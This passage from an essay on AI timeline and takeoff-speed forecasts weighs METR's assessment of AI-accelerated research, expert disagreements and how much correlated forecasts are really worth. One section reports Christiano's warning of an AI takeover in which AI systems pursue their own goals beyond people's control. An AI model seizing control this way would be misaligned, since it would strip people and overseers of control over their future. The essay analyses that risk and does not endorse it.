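| Extend the growth in reported staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in AI's share of Anthropic's research work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

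The methods share much of their data, so the agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks. METR said a speedup of only 1.3 times would not be surprising, and if that is the true figure, several of these dates are too early. The date in the last row also moves later when the group adds its estimate that AI was making progress only 1.2 times as fast in May. The first row is the most interesting because it involves no feedback beyond today's level. If the group is right about how much research ability is still missing, AI could take over AI research next year without any further speedup.

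Others drew different conclusions from the same report. Cotra pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but we can't tell from a single doubling whether it will compound. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that forecasters should have revised their dates months sooner, when the companies themselves were describing the speedup. That is a little harsh, since the companies had reasons to exaggerate and METR was the first outside group to check.

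Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities that people have, as he argued for a year and a half, but he has come to believe that AI research done by AI may supply those abilities.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was much less persuaded. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone within three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep the self-improvement loop going over many orders of magnitude of improvement. His median date for full automation is 2040.

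### Has Christiano given up on a slow takeoff?

Christiano made the best-known case for a slow takeoff, so his recent warnings look like a change of mind. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto at Hinton's invitation. The journalist Paul Wells reports in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) that Christiano opened by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

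These figures are for takeover, which also requires people to lose control, so they don't measure takeoff speed. His estimate that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down is more relevant.

He explained part of his reasoning in the second lecture, which the technology site BetaKit covered in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He accepted that machine learning is messier and needs more compute, but said it also attracts far more investment. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

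His old test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027, the result would depend on how quickly output grew afterward. Suppose world output grows 3% a year until the end of 2027 and then doubles in 2028. Output would have grown only about 13% in the four years before 2028, so takeoff would be fast. But if new factories and power stations take time to build, output might grow about 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. It would then have doubled over the four years to the end of 2029 without doubling in any single year, and takeoff could still count as slow.

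That second case would pass the test for the wrong reason, because superintelligence would cause nearly all of the growth. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence arrived. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses this test as an example in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, where he argues that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts that the field relies on too much.

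Christiano otherwise still describes AI gradually taking over more of AI research, with each gain bringing the next one sooner, much like the shrinking doublings he discussed with Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds this picture remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano was also never certain of a slow takeoff, and even in 2018 he gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

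He is probably describing the late stage of the process he always expected, but that stage may arrive before the early stage has changed the economy much. If it does, crude AI researchers will still have come before great ones, as he predicted, but the world will not have had the years he expected it to have to adjust in between.

### Slow institutions and steady progress

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect society to take a long time to adjust to AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. Their priorities are reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's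 risks.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that this kind of disagreement explains most of the remaining dispute over AI risk. She writes that many people who aren't very worried have come to expect AGI soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

The argument from slow institutions is strong for hospitals, courts and building sites. It's weaker for AI companies, which can change how they work without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic already uses AI for more than 80% of its code. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while most employers were still in the early stages of adopting AI. Kapoor and his co-authors would then be right about the economy, but its slow pace would offer little protection against what the AI could do from inside a data centre. Their view implies a slow takeoff in capability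 only if AI research has slow steps too. Their best evidence that it does is the difficulty of automating open-ended research.

Smith accepts fast progress, but in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) he argues that steady progress would bring much the same dangers as an explosion. An AI able to design a dangerous virus is dangerous whether or not progress was accelerating when it arrived. If AI keeps improving at twice its old pace, ten years of the old progress will take five years. An explosion might fit that progress into one year, but policymakers would have to prepare for the same systems in either case.

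A faster takeoff would leave less time to build defences, though, and some defences can't be hurried. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but viruses spread by themselves, while somebody has to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person. A country could build and test vaccine factories in five years, but with only one year it would mostly have to use what it already had. Smith's argument is therefore a good reason to start preparing whatever one believes about takeoff, but the speed still matters.

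### Counting the same evidence twice

Many of the November forecasts depend on METR's assessment, and METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Lifland and colleagues cite the assessment as their main reason. Cotra works at METR, though she had read only the public version, and she thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as a reaction to the same report. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview added to his reasons for shortening his own forecast. These four warnings therefore rest largely on one source.

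A standard formula shows how much this matters. If forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, then averaging *n* forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred to only 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation among these forecasts, but it must be high among people who read the same report and comment on one another's drafts.

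Track records don't yet help much in choosing between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts, and that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Within a year, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts several years later and then most of the way back. This mainly shows how uncertain its dates are, and another large revision would not be surprising. The group deserves credit for publishing each change and for saying that its model had missed the speedup.

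Disagreement among informed people may be more useful than their average estimate, because it is a rough measure of how much the evidence leaves unresolved. Erdil and Kokotajlo both know the public evidence, but one puts the chance of a software explosion at least two and a half times as high as the other does.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts can also be tested. If a software explosion happens within three years, a reader who started out trusting them equally should trust Kokotajlo at least 2.5 times as much as Erdil, and perhaps more than five times. If it doesn't happen, the reader should trust Erdil at least 1.6 times as much as Kokotajlo. Some evidence may come sooner, since Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.
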